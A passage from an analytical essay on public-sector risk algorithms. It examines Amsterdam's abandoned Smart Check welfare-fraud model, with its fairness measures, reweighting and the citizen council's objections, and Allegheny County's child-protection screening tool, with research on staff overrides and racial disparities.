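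Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier applications for benefits. The designers left out gender and nationality, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department.

When the model flagged an application, staff still made the decision about the benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in its Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the case deserved investigation, a colleague investigated it, and a third person made the decision. Staff could also send on an application that the model had let through. For an applicant who was wrongly flagged, though, the main harm was the investigation itself.

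### The advice to stop

The Participation Council, made up of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on work and benefits, whether or not the city had asked. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the Smart Check team met the council at the end of 2021 and presented the algorithm's purpose, its data and parameters, an analysis of bias, and how it would change the handling of applications. The team answered questions, and the members then deliberated before giving formal advice on the use of the algorithm. Two further meetings did not persuade them. "Everyone was against it," Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, told the journalists.

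In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The members objected to variables such as year of birth because they considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. They thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

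The development team responded to the complaint about variables by reducing their number and removing several that could introduce bias, including age. By the city's account, it also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But a model with fewer features still scores every applicant to find a few errors, and no choice of features gives residents control over whether the city scores them. The council had influenced the design of Smart Check but not the city's decision to build it. After six months, the council's members stopped taking part.

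Their advice was not binding. Article 47 of the Participation Act, the Dutch law on social assistance, requires each municipality to let the people concerned advise early on policy, join regular meetings and propose agenda items, and to give them the support and information they need. It gives them no veto. The city had asked for advice on the use of the algorithm, so "do not use it" was a proper answer, but no rule specified how the city had to respond. By then the team had also been working for about two years, which made that answer harder to accept.

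There is a case against letting 15 unelected people decide for a city that had around 35,000 welfare recipients by the end of 2024. A better selection might also have helped applicants whom caseworkers were needlessly sending to investigators. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have accepted the idea, because emotions about the benefits system ran too high and members feared another scandal. Others probably shared their distrust. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics found that people who depend on benefits are the most sceptical of automated decisions about them. Henk Kroon, who assists recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, gave the journalists a practical reason for distrust: software makes mistakes harder to correct, because officials can hide behind it.

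The elected city council had the standing to weigh these interests and overrule the Participation Council. But officials told councillors about the project only in March 2023, the month they had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said it was clear that officials were informing them, not asking for a vote. The city had therefore set aside the objections of the people affected without a decision from their elected representatives.

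### Four fairness measures

In May 2022, two months after the advice to stop, the city's analysts tested the first model for bias. They ran it on applications from the previous year, and investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. A flag counted as wrong if the application did not warrant investigation.

Lighthouse Reports describes four ways to compare flags or wrong flags between groups. These are the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

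| Fairness measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ those who warranted no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

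On each measure, the model treats the groups equally if their figures match. It looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but against Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistakes. Among people with nothing wrong in their applications, the model flagged 44 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent of the Dutch.

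The groups' base rates, the shares of applicants who did warrant investigation, explain much of this. We can recover them from the table. The false positive share and the false positive rate both have the wrongly flagged on top, so dividing one by the other leaves the share of the group that warranted no investigation. For Dutch applicants that is 13.70/25.86, or 53 per cent, which makes the base rate 47 per cent. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68/43.88, or 40 per cent, and the base rate is 60 per cent. The results for 1,000 people in each group then look like this:

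| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rightly | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Missed by the model | 261 | 243 |
| Left alone, rightly | 393 | 226 |

The base rates of 47 and 60 per cent seem to describe the training data rather than ordinary applicants. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, while the training data came entirely from past investigations, more than half of which were warranted. The gap between the groups may also reflect how caseworkers chose those cases. If they had sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, a smaller share of the Dutch investigations would have been justified.

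Every measure except statistical parity also depends on the investigators' judgement of what counts as a problem, which the city admitted was subjective. If investigators were stricter with migrants, they would have recorded some wrong flags as correct. On the three measures that count wrong flags, the model would then appear fairer to migrants than it was.

### Why the measures conflict

Let *p* be a group's base rate, and let the detection rate be the share of people warranting investigation whom the model flags. For each person in the group, the model makes on average

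- wrong flags = false positive rate × (1 − *p*)
- right flags = detection rate × *p*

Dividing one by the other gives

wrong flags / right flags = (false positive rate / detection rate) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

Suppose a model has the same false positive rate and the same detection rate in both groups. The first fraction on the right is then the same for both, but the last term is smaller for the group with the higher base rate. That group therefore has fewer wrong flags for each right one, which means a lower false discovery rate. With a false positive rate of 30 per cent and a detection rate of 50 per cent in each group, 40 per cent of the flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 29 per cent of those on non-Dutch applicants.

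A model that correctly flags at least some people can therefore have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags only if the base rates are equal or it never flags anyone wrongly. Even a perfect model would not produce statistical parity here, because it would flag 47 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other.

Some of the measures are compatible. The false positive share is the share of people flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so if two groups are equal on any two of these three measures, they are also equal on the third, as long as the model makes some mistakes. A model could flag 40 per cent of each group and be wrong about 35 per cent of those flags, giving both groups a false positive share of 14 per cent. The false positive rates would still differ, because 14 per cent of each group amounts to 26 per cent of the Dutch applicants who warranted no investigation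 and 35 per cent of the non-Dutch ones.

Fairness measures that cannot all reach equality together can still all move closer to it. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it says that less bias on one measure "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". Suppose that, compared with Smart Check's first version, a better model rightly flags 40 more of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and wrongly flags 20 fewer of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. All four gaps between the two groups would narrow.

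| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 13.1 |

The difference matters to an operator because a city that believes every improvement must cause an equal harm elsewhere has no reason to look for better data. The trade-off becomes strict only near the limit of what a model can predict, and a first model trained on 3,400 subjective judgements was probably some way from that limit.

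### The city's choice, and the reweighting

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it considered needless investigation the main harm and wanted each group to bear an equal part of it. Officials thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. Their reasoning fits the aim of bothering fewer people, but the false positive share divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, including those who did warrant investigation. If 15 per cent of each group were wrongly flagged, the city would call the result fair, even though the wrong flags would fall on 28 per cent of the Dutch applicants with nothing to find and about 37 per cent of their non-Dutch counterparts.

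Officials decided within the project whether to equalise the burden on groups or the risk to blameless individuals. That is a question about values, and more data could not have answered it. IJmker later complained that the city's many protocols had obscured political questions such as "What is bias?", which the elected council had never settled.

The first model did badly by the city's measure. It was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

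The team responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data hold 100 investigations of people with a Western nationality, 47 of them justified, and 100 of people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them justified. To make both groups look as if 53.5 per cent of their cases were justified, an analyst can use these weights:

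| | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 53.5/47 ≈ 1.14 | 46.5/53 ≈ 0.88 |
| Non-Western | 53.5/60 ≈ 0.89 | 46.5/40 ≈ 1.16 |

The city set its weights in the same directions. Training with these weights weakens any link the model would otherwise learn between suspicion and traits common among non-Western applicants.

On the earlier applications, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants nearly the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, and the city had not looked at parenthood. Nationality was not among the 15 features, so reweighting could only change how other traits counted, which was bound to affect people who had those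 traits for different reasons.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, was advising the city informally. He warned officials that equal treatment of migrants as a whole does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. Analysts can test such subgroups, but bias becomes harder to tell from chance as the groups get smaller.

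### The pilot

The pilot on live applications began in April, according to the city, or in June, according to Lighthouse Reports, and ran until August 2023. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

Lighthouse Reports found that the biases had returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than the ones caseworkers had started.

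Investigations rose because the designers had set the threshold using data in which more than half of the cases warranted investigation, then applied it to a population in which few did. If 7 per cent of ordinary applicants warranted investigation, a false positive rate of 26 per cent would mean about 240 wrong flags per 1,000 people. Caseworkers had flagged only about 70 per 1,000 in total. The real error rates on ordinary applications may well have been lower, but the threshold clearly pushed investigations up, and raising it would have helped.

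The reversal of the biases is harder to explain, and part of it may be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one man in ten, a rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged one man in five, chance would produce a 22 per cent difference only about one time in thirty. A pilot of this size could therefore detect severe bias but not rule out moderate bias.

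The city's own evaluation was more favourable. It concluded at the end of 2023 that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings, because if investigations become more frequent but no more successful, the number that find nothing must rise. The city could not compare the two methods directly, because the model replaced the caseworkers' selection entirely during the pilot and nobody recorded which of the same applicants the caseworkers would have flagged.

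De Zwart recommended in early November that the city end the project, arguing that its usefulness did not justify an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it because the city could not rule out unwanted discrimination. De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months of testing. In April 2024 the city council agreed with the alderman. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

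openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation "crucial" to the project and notes that the councillors' final concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. That is true of discrimination, which van der Vliet said was one of the reasons her group had opposed the pilot. But the city stopped because of its test results, which the members had not needed in order to object. Had the pilot shown equal figures for every group, their complaints about personal data and democratic control would have stood exactly as before, and the city would probably have kept the algorithm.

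### The process the city went back to

When the city ended Smart Check, caseworkers took over the first selection again. The city had also tested them for bias and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that stopping was "a decision to go back to the analog process", which had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, and pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

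The city executive had made a similar argument a month before the project ended. In *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), its reply to the city's Court of Audit, it rejected a ban on algorithms, saying that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker and that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect. The alderman's condition supports this argument in one respect, since no finite test can rule out discrimination with certainty and the caseworkers would have failed the condition too. Demanding certainty only from the algorithm amounts to deciding not to use one, which may be the right decision but needs a different justification.

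One possible justification is that a model applies the same mistake to every application in the city, whereas caseworkers' mistakes vary and a colleague may catch them. De Zwart offered another, doubting that a government may legitimately use past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Van der Vliet needed neither argument to be consistent, because her group had always said that the existing process was discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, on the constant demand for documents, and on the distrust with which officials treated recipients. A fairness measure for selecting people to investigate could address none of these. (How much staff should be able to correct a score is a separate matter, and one that Allegheny County's child protection screening tests more directly.)

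Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a letter to councillors drafted in 2024, lists existing safeguards: a second employee checks every decision on an application, staff can take a course on prejudice, and the city does not ask about or record religion and origin. The draft leaves space for a possible reference to the Smart Check analysis. A second check catches individual mistakes, but two colleagues with the same habits will tend to agree. Not recording origin keeps it out of the caseworker's view but also makes unequal treatment by origin harder to measure.

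### After Smart Check

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. But the entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still presents the model as fairer and more effective than staff and describes the pilot as if it were under way. It does not explain why the city gave up on the model.

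The city does use software to help give people money. Since July 2025, an algorithm has selected applications that qualify for relief from municipal taxes, and an employee makes the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. Under a separate scheme for self-employed people, the city automatically grants about 5 per cent of applications when the answers match other records, according to the register. These tools are used to identify people to approve, so an applicant they miss should face an ordinary human check, not an investigation. De Zwart had suggested going further, with an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to social assistance but have not applied.

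Amsterdam has also written advice for its own staff. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, from openresearch.amsterdam, tells them to say clearly from the start what citizens can influence and to explain their choices afterwards. It adds that decisions will sometimes depart from what citizens said. In 2024 a team working on image recognition in public spaces set up a citizen panel that stays involved throughout research and development. This should let residents object before the main choices are fixed, but the city still makes the decision.

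Other Dutch cities have shown the same gap between rules and practice. Rotterdam suspended its welfare fraud algorithm after an investigation by Lighthouse Reports. It has an advisory council on algorithms, the Algoritmeadviesraad, but the members are academic experts. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* reports that Rotterdam's Court of Audit criticised the city for letting officials set policy that belongs to politicians, and for not acting on a promise to involve residents. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) found that staff in Utrecht do not always follow the city's rules on algorithms, so it is not always clear whether they have done enough to reduce the risks. Bits of Freedom (2025), citing the childcare benefits scandal, warned that algorithms without good safeguards can lead to bias,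 discrimination and arbitrary treatment.

In January 2024, two months after the alderman stopped Smart Check, the city council abolished the Participation Council. The decision cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention the algorithm (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). For a year, the city consulted interest groups without an ordinance requiring it to.

A new Advisory Council replaced the Participation Council under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The executive appoints its members and must give them timely information and practical support. When the executive asks for advice, they have six weeks to answer and can extend this once by up to four weeks. The executive must expressly weigh advice that arrives on time but may ignore late advice. The Participation Council took longer than these ten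 weeks over Smart Check, from the first presentation in late 2021 to its letter in March 2022. Its former members cannot join the new council. The city says this rule gives other people a turn, but it also excludes those who know most about the last algorithm.

The duty to weigh advice expressly might make it harder for the executive to ignore a call to stop without comment. But the ordinance does not require the executive to publish its reasons, try to reach agreement or refer the dispute to the elected council, so the advice is still not binding. Later that year the city also changed who can sit on the citizens' council. The original ordinance reserved every seat for welfare clients and representatives of their organisations, whereas Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) guarantees them at least six of a maximum of twelve.

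## Child protection screening in Allegheny County: letting staff depart from the score

Amsterdam's pilot revealed little about how well staff corrected the model. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, child protection hotline staff have seen a risk score for most reported families since August 2016, and they may depart from it. Several groups of researchers have studied how they do so, and disagree about whether the staff or the software deserves credit for the results.

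### How a family gets its score

Teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours call the hotline to report suspected maltreatment. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect. A call screener questions the caller, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to investigate. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, and a supervisor decides.

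Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe how the tool works. For each child in the household, it estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses records on everyone named in the report, such as earlier reports, court cases and jail stays. Race is not among the predictors. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and staff see only the result for the highest-scoring child. (The first version, which the county used until late 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and displayed the higher of the two scores.)

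If the highest score is 18 or more and the family has a child under 16, the screen shows a "high risk" label without a number, and the default is to investigate. A supervisor must explicitly approve any exception. If no child scores above 12 and every child is at least seven years old, the screen shows a "low risk" label and the recommendation is not to investigate, but staff can still do so without special approval. In all other cases, staff see the number and there is no default. The investigator who later visits the family does not see the score.

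Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. But the model was trained to predict removal from the home, which caseworkers and a judge decide. Removal is an imperfect measure of harm because some harm is never discovered, and a court may remove a child who would have been safe at home.

### What the decision has to balance

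A screener who dismisses a report may leave a child in danger. Accepting the report sends an investigator to question the parents at home, and perhaps the child's teachers, and some of these investigations end with a court separating the family. Protecting children therefore conflicts with keeping families together whenever the evidence is weak, as it often is after one phone call.

Investigations also burden some families more than others. Black people make up 13.5 per cent of the county's population, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. County records contain more about poor families because they use public services, whereas a family with private insurance can see a therapist without the county knowing. More data may help staff find children in danger, but it also means more surveillance of people who have asked the government for help.

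The county also wanted screening decisions to be more consistent. Before 2016, whether it investigated a family could depend on which screener answered the phone. Screeners had hundreds of pieces of data about a family but little guidance on how to use them, and they learned almost nothing about what happened to the children afterwards.

Figures from Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest how staff have traded these aims against each other. Of every 1,000 discretionary reports involving Black children after the tool arrived, staff dismissed 27 in which the child was removed from home within six months, and investigated 412 in which no removal followed. That is about 15 investigations without a removal for each apparent miss. For white children the ratio was about 30. Not all of the 412 investigations were mistakes, because an investigation can help a family even if the child stays at home. But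 the county's records can't show how many needless visits are worth making to find one more child in danger. That question is like the one about weighing lost homes against wasted grants in the rent fund.

### Whether staff caught wrong scores

A software fault created a test that would have been unethical to run deliberately. For roughly the tool's first year and a half, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so parts of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores the model should have produced. They analysed 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 on which staff had a free choice. Most of the errors in the scores were small.

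The tool changed which reports staff investigated. The overall share they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, but among families whose correct score put them in the high-risk group, it rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

However, staff did correct some of the tool's errors. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the families whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, against 15 per cent of the rest. Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high, and did so clearly only at the top of the scale. When the tool wrongly flagged an investigation as mandatory, they still investigated 57 per cent of the time, not much less than the 66 per cent for all such flags. Their corrections therefore did more to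 find children the tool had missed than to spare families it had wrongly flagged.

Screeners may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. They normally form a recommendation before they run the tool, and they could still see the correct records in the database. A screener who decided from those records and ignored the score would produce much the same pattern of decisions as one who spotted an error. The study also compares staff decisions with the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. It shows that staff recognised families whom a working model would have rated as risky, but it doesn't show that they knew which children were in danger.

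Letting staff depart from the score was a safeguard that depended on their ability to reach a judgement without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and ask whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. This doesn't necessarily make their decisions worse, but it suggests that the safeguard could weaken as experienced staff leave.

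Staff elsewhere also use risk scores selectively. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, where the same developers built a tool. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they usually explained it away by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision. Some of those explanations may be right, but a caseworker could use them to dismiss any score.

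### Racial gaps, and what to compare them with

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares staff decisions on reports from August 2016 to May 2018 with what would have happened if the software had decided alone. A rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more, which the first version of the tool labelled high risk, would have meant investigating 71 per cent of the Black children and 51 per cent of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff who used the tool investigated 62 and 53 per cent, a gap of 9 points.

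The county then sent the researchers updated data and advice on how to prepare it. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations and found gaps of 17.9 and 7.1 points, so the main finding held. But the result on accuracy changed. In the first analysis the rule's decisions were more accurate than the staff's, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent, while with the new data the staff's were more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent. The researchers concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

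Random disagreement with the rule would also have narrowed the gap, so a smaller gap does not by itself show good judgement. In the first analysis, staff departed from the rule for about 36 per cent of children of each race. If the county had instead reversed 36 per cent of the rule's decisions at random, every group's rate would have moved towards 50 per cent, and the gap would have been multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.28. It would have shrunk from 20 points to 5.6, a smaller gap than staff left after considering each case.

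Cheng and colleagues found better evidence that staff had reasons for departing from the score when they interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors and watched them at work. One family scored 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in investigating. Another family scored 11, which the caseworker considered low, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and serious dental problems. Any one or two of these would not have been enough. Staff complained that the tool ignored what the caller had alleged. They also thought it overstated the risk for families with long records in public systems. Black families tend to have longer records, so correcting for this reduced the racial gap whether or not staff intended it.

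Staff applied different values. Four caseworkers and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on race, while five caseworkers said they considered a family's race to account for prejudice among the people who make reports. Two families with identical circumstances might therefore get different treatment, which the tool was supposed to prevent.

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison with a score-only rule as "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not, using 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. Afterwards, the gap fell by 3.3 points. The table shows these results alongside the updated figures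 from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, which count children instead of reports and include only 19 months of data from before the tool.

| Comparison | First gap, in points | Second gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone, then staff with the score (2016–18) | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool, then staff with it (2015–18) | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool, then staff with it (2010–19) | 10.9 | 7.6 |

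The first row supports keeping people in the process, and the third supports keeping the tool. Both results can hold because a score can be more uneven than staff decisions and still make those decisions somewhat more even-handed. The second row suggests that the tool's own effect may have been small.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest effect among families with scores of 18 or more, for whom the racial gap fell by 6 points, or about 65 per cent. The default for these families is to investigate, and the developers credit this default with much of the improvement. So the gap shrank most where the county restricted staff discretion, which complicates the lesson that discretion protects Black families. It shrank partly because the county investigated more high-risk white families, which is fairer by this measure but does not reduce surveillance of anyone.

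A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the same time. The overall gap also widened again in later years, although the improvement among high-risk families lasted. For removals, the researchers used the abuse cases that the county must always investigate as a control group. The gap in removals fell by 1.7 points relative to that group, but the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool.

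Trials that randomise access to a score give stronger evidence about such tools, though not about Allegheny's. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. *Better Together?* (2025), another field experiment, found that access to a score reduced racial gaps in investigations among low-risk children. Only 4 per cent of the children in that agency's system were Black, so the result may not hold in a county where Black children appear in half of the reports.

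### Policy choices inside the score

An override corrects one decision but leaves the model unchanged. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), by researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, audits the version of the tool that the county used in 2021. It argues that the tool's developers made policy through choices that appeared technical. The developers had described their cut-off for choosing variables as "rather arbitrary".

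One of these choices was to give the whole family the highest score of any child in it. In the audit's hypothetical example, children aged 5, 10 and 15 score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The report concerns the five-year-old, but staff see a high-risk label. A supervisor can override the label but cannot tell from the screen that the five-year-old scored only 5.

This choice also affects large families more. Each point on the scale covers 5 per cent of the children in the developers' test data, so about 15 per cent of them score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of three children scored 18 or more would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39 per cent. The real increase is smaller because siblings share much of their family's history. Under the county's household rule, 33 per cent of Black households counted as high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households.

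Another choice was to use as much data as possible, including records from jails and mental health services, although those systems have treated some communities unequally. The auditors also objected to predictors that a parent can never change. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2023) says that these cast "permanent suspicion" on families and that parents with disabilities may never escape a flag. A mother who recovers from an illness and raises her children well for ten years may still have the illness on her record.

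The high-risk label can mislead staff too. According to the audit, courts remove fewer than half of the children who get the top score of 20. Screeners who see "high risk" without a number or an explanation might well assume the danger is greater than that, and so be slower to override the label.

### What parents and frontline workers wanted

Screeners can add what they know, but they speak for families only indirectly. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports on seven online workshops with 35 people, most of whom were parents whom agencies had investigated, people who worked in child welfare, or both. The majority were Black or Latina women in New York or California, so the results do not describe opinion in Allegheny County. The researchers asked participants whether agencies should use predictive tools at all, which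 had not been asked in earlier workshops that child welfare agencies helped to run.

Of the 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current tools would improve outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. A parent who had called a domestic violence hotline for help said she got an investigation instead and lost her child to foster care. She expected a score to become one more thing for parents to fight. Workers worried that their employer would blame them if they disagreed with a score and a child then died.

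Many participants wanted families to get money, childcare, housing or medical help before anyone reported them. One caseworker said that foster parents in her county got at least $1,000 a month for a child, while a mother on welfare might get $300 to $400 in total. Some participants would let an algorithm decide who gets priority for this help. Others feared that this would only bring more families to the agency's attention, since people who use services have more contact with the professionals who make reports. The same worry applies to Hello Baby, a separate predictive tool that Allegheny County already uses for prevention.

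Another participant, a former foster child who now ran a private agency, said that a family's six earlier cases show that an agency failed them six times, and are no evidence about the parents. She wanted the records used to evaluate agencies, and said a model that scores families should at least include which worker they had and what help they received. Two participants proposed software to advise teachers and doctors when not to make a report. If agencies kept using predictive tools, participants wanted strict limits on their purpose, regular checks for racial bias, and a say for families in the rules.

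Several people wanted no predictive tool. They suggested better training and working conditions, changes in the law, or giving families the money that agencies spend on software. Some wanted to abolish the child welfare system. A few thought that a tool with better data could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms took shape.

The researchers recruited through their own contacts and an organisation for affected parents, which probably attracted people with bad experiences of the system. They also spoke to very few former foster children, who might be more worried about cases that an agency missed. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that in earlier community studies, families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools. People's answers seem to depend on which use they have in mind and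 whether the question lets them reject it.

### The county's defence

The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received no reply when they published. The county generally replies to critics that the tool supports professional judgement and does not replace it. The evidence on overrides largely supports this. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors declined to investigate 21 per cent of the children whom the tool's first version had marked for mandatory investigation.

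According to county documents that Cheng and colleagues cite, for 45 per cent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without benefits. A supervisor answered that other records common among poor families could still raise their scores. The second version of the tool stopped using public benefits as a predictor and added birth records.

The county also commissioned an ethical review before it introduced the tool. The reviewers, Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. According to an older version of the county's page, they added that failing to use the most accurate method would also raise ethical problems. This argument is serious because refusing to use better predictions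 can leave children in danger. But it concerns accuracy at predicting what the agency and the courts will do, and it applies only if the county's task is to choose among ways of predicting. Comparing the accuracy of those methods does not address a parent's request for rent assistance instead of an investigation.

Rittenhouse and colleagues offer the fullest defence of the tool by its developers. After it was introduced, apparent misses, in which staff dismissed a report and the child was later removed, fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children. Investigations with no removal fell by 4 per cent for both groups, although they rose among the highest-risk families. Among 29 screeners who worked in both periods, racial gaps in decisions varied less from one screener to another. The researchers conclude that worries about equity should not automatically disqualify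 an algorithm, but they warn other places not to assume the same results.

Oregon stopped using its algorithm after people raised concerns about its effect on Black families, and California abandoned plans for one partly for the same reason. Allegheny County has updated its tool several times and still presents it as part of the hotline's work.

### Whose judgement an override adds

Discretion lets staff use facts the model doesn't receive, such as the allegation itself or a child's absence from the home. It also lets them apply values the developers did not build in, for example by refusing to hold a parent's use of public mental health care against her. The software fault showed that this discretion can matter in routine work.

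But an override reflects the values of whoever handles the report. Families did not choose the screeners, and the screeners disagree even about whether to consider race. Staff initiate overrides, so an override is not a way for families to contest a decision. A legal right to human review would at least let a family request one. Fear of blame may also bias workers toward investigating, since a child's death after a dismissed report makes news and an unnecessary home visit rarely does.

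The county's managers have already given avoiding missed danger priority over avoiding needless intrusion. Staff need special approval to leave a high-scoring family alone but none to investigate a low-scoring one. That may be the right priority for children at high risk, and it seems to have narrowed the racial gap. But it is a general policy, so the county could consult affected families about it, whereas an override can only make exceptions to it.

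A screener also cannot act on the larger objections from the workshops. A supervisor who shares them can decline to investigate one family, but cannot take jail records out of the model, move the threshold from 18 to 19, or spend the tool's budget on childcare. Parents who reject the tool, like the council in Amsterdam that told the city to stop, need an answer from someone with authority over the whole system.

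## Contested speech online: choosing a jury, or requiring agreement across a divide

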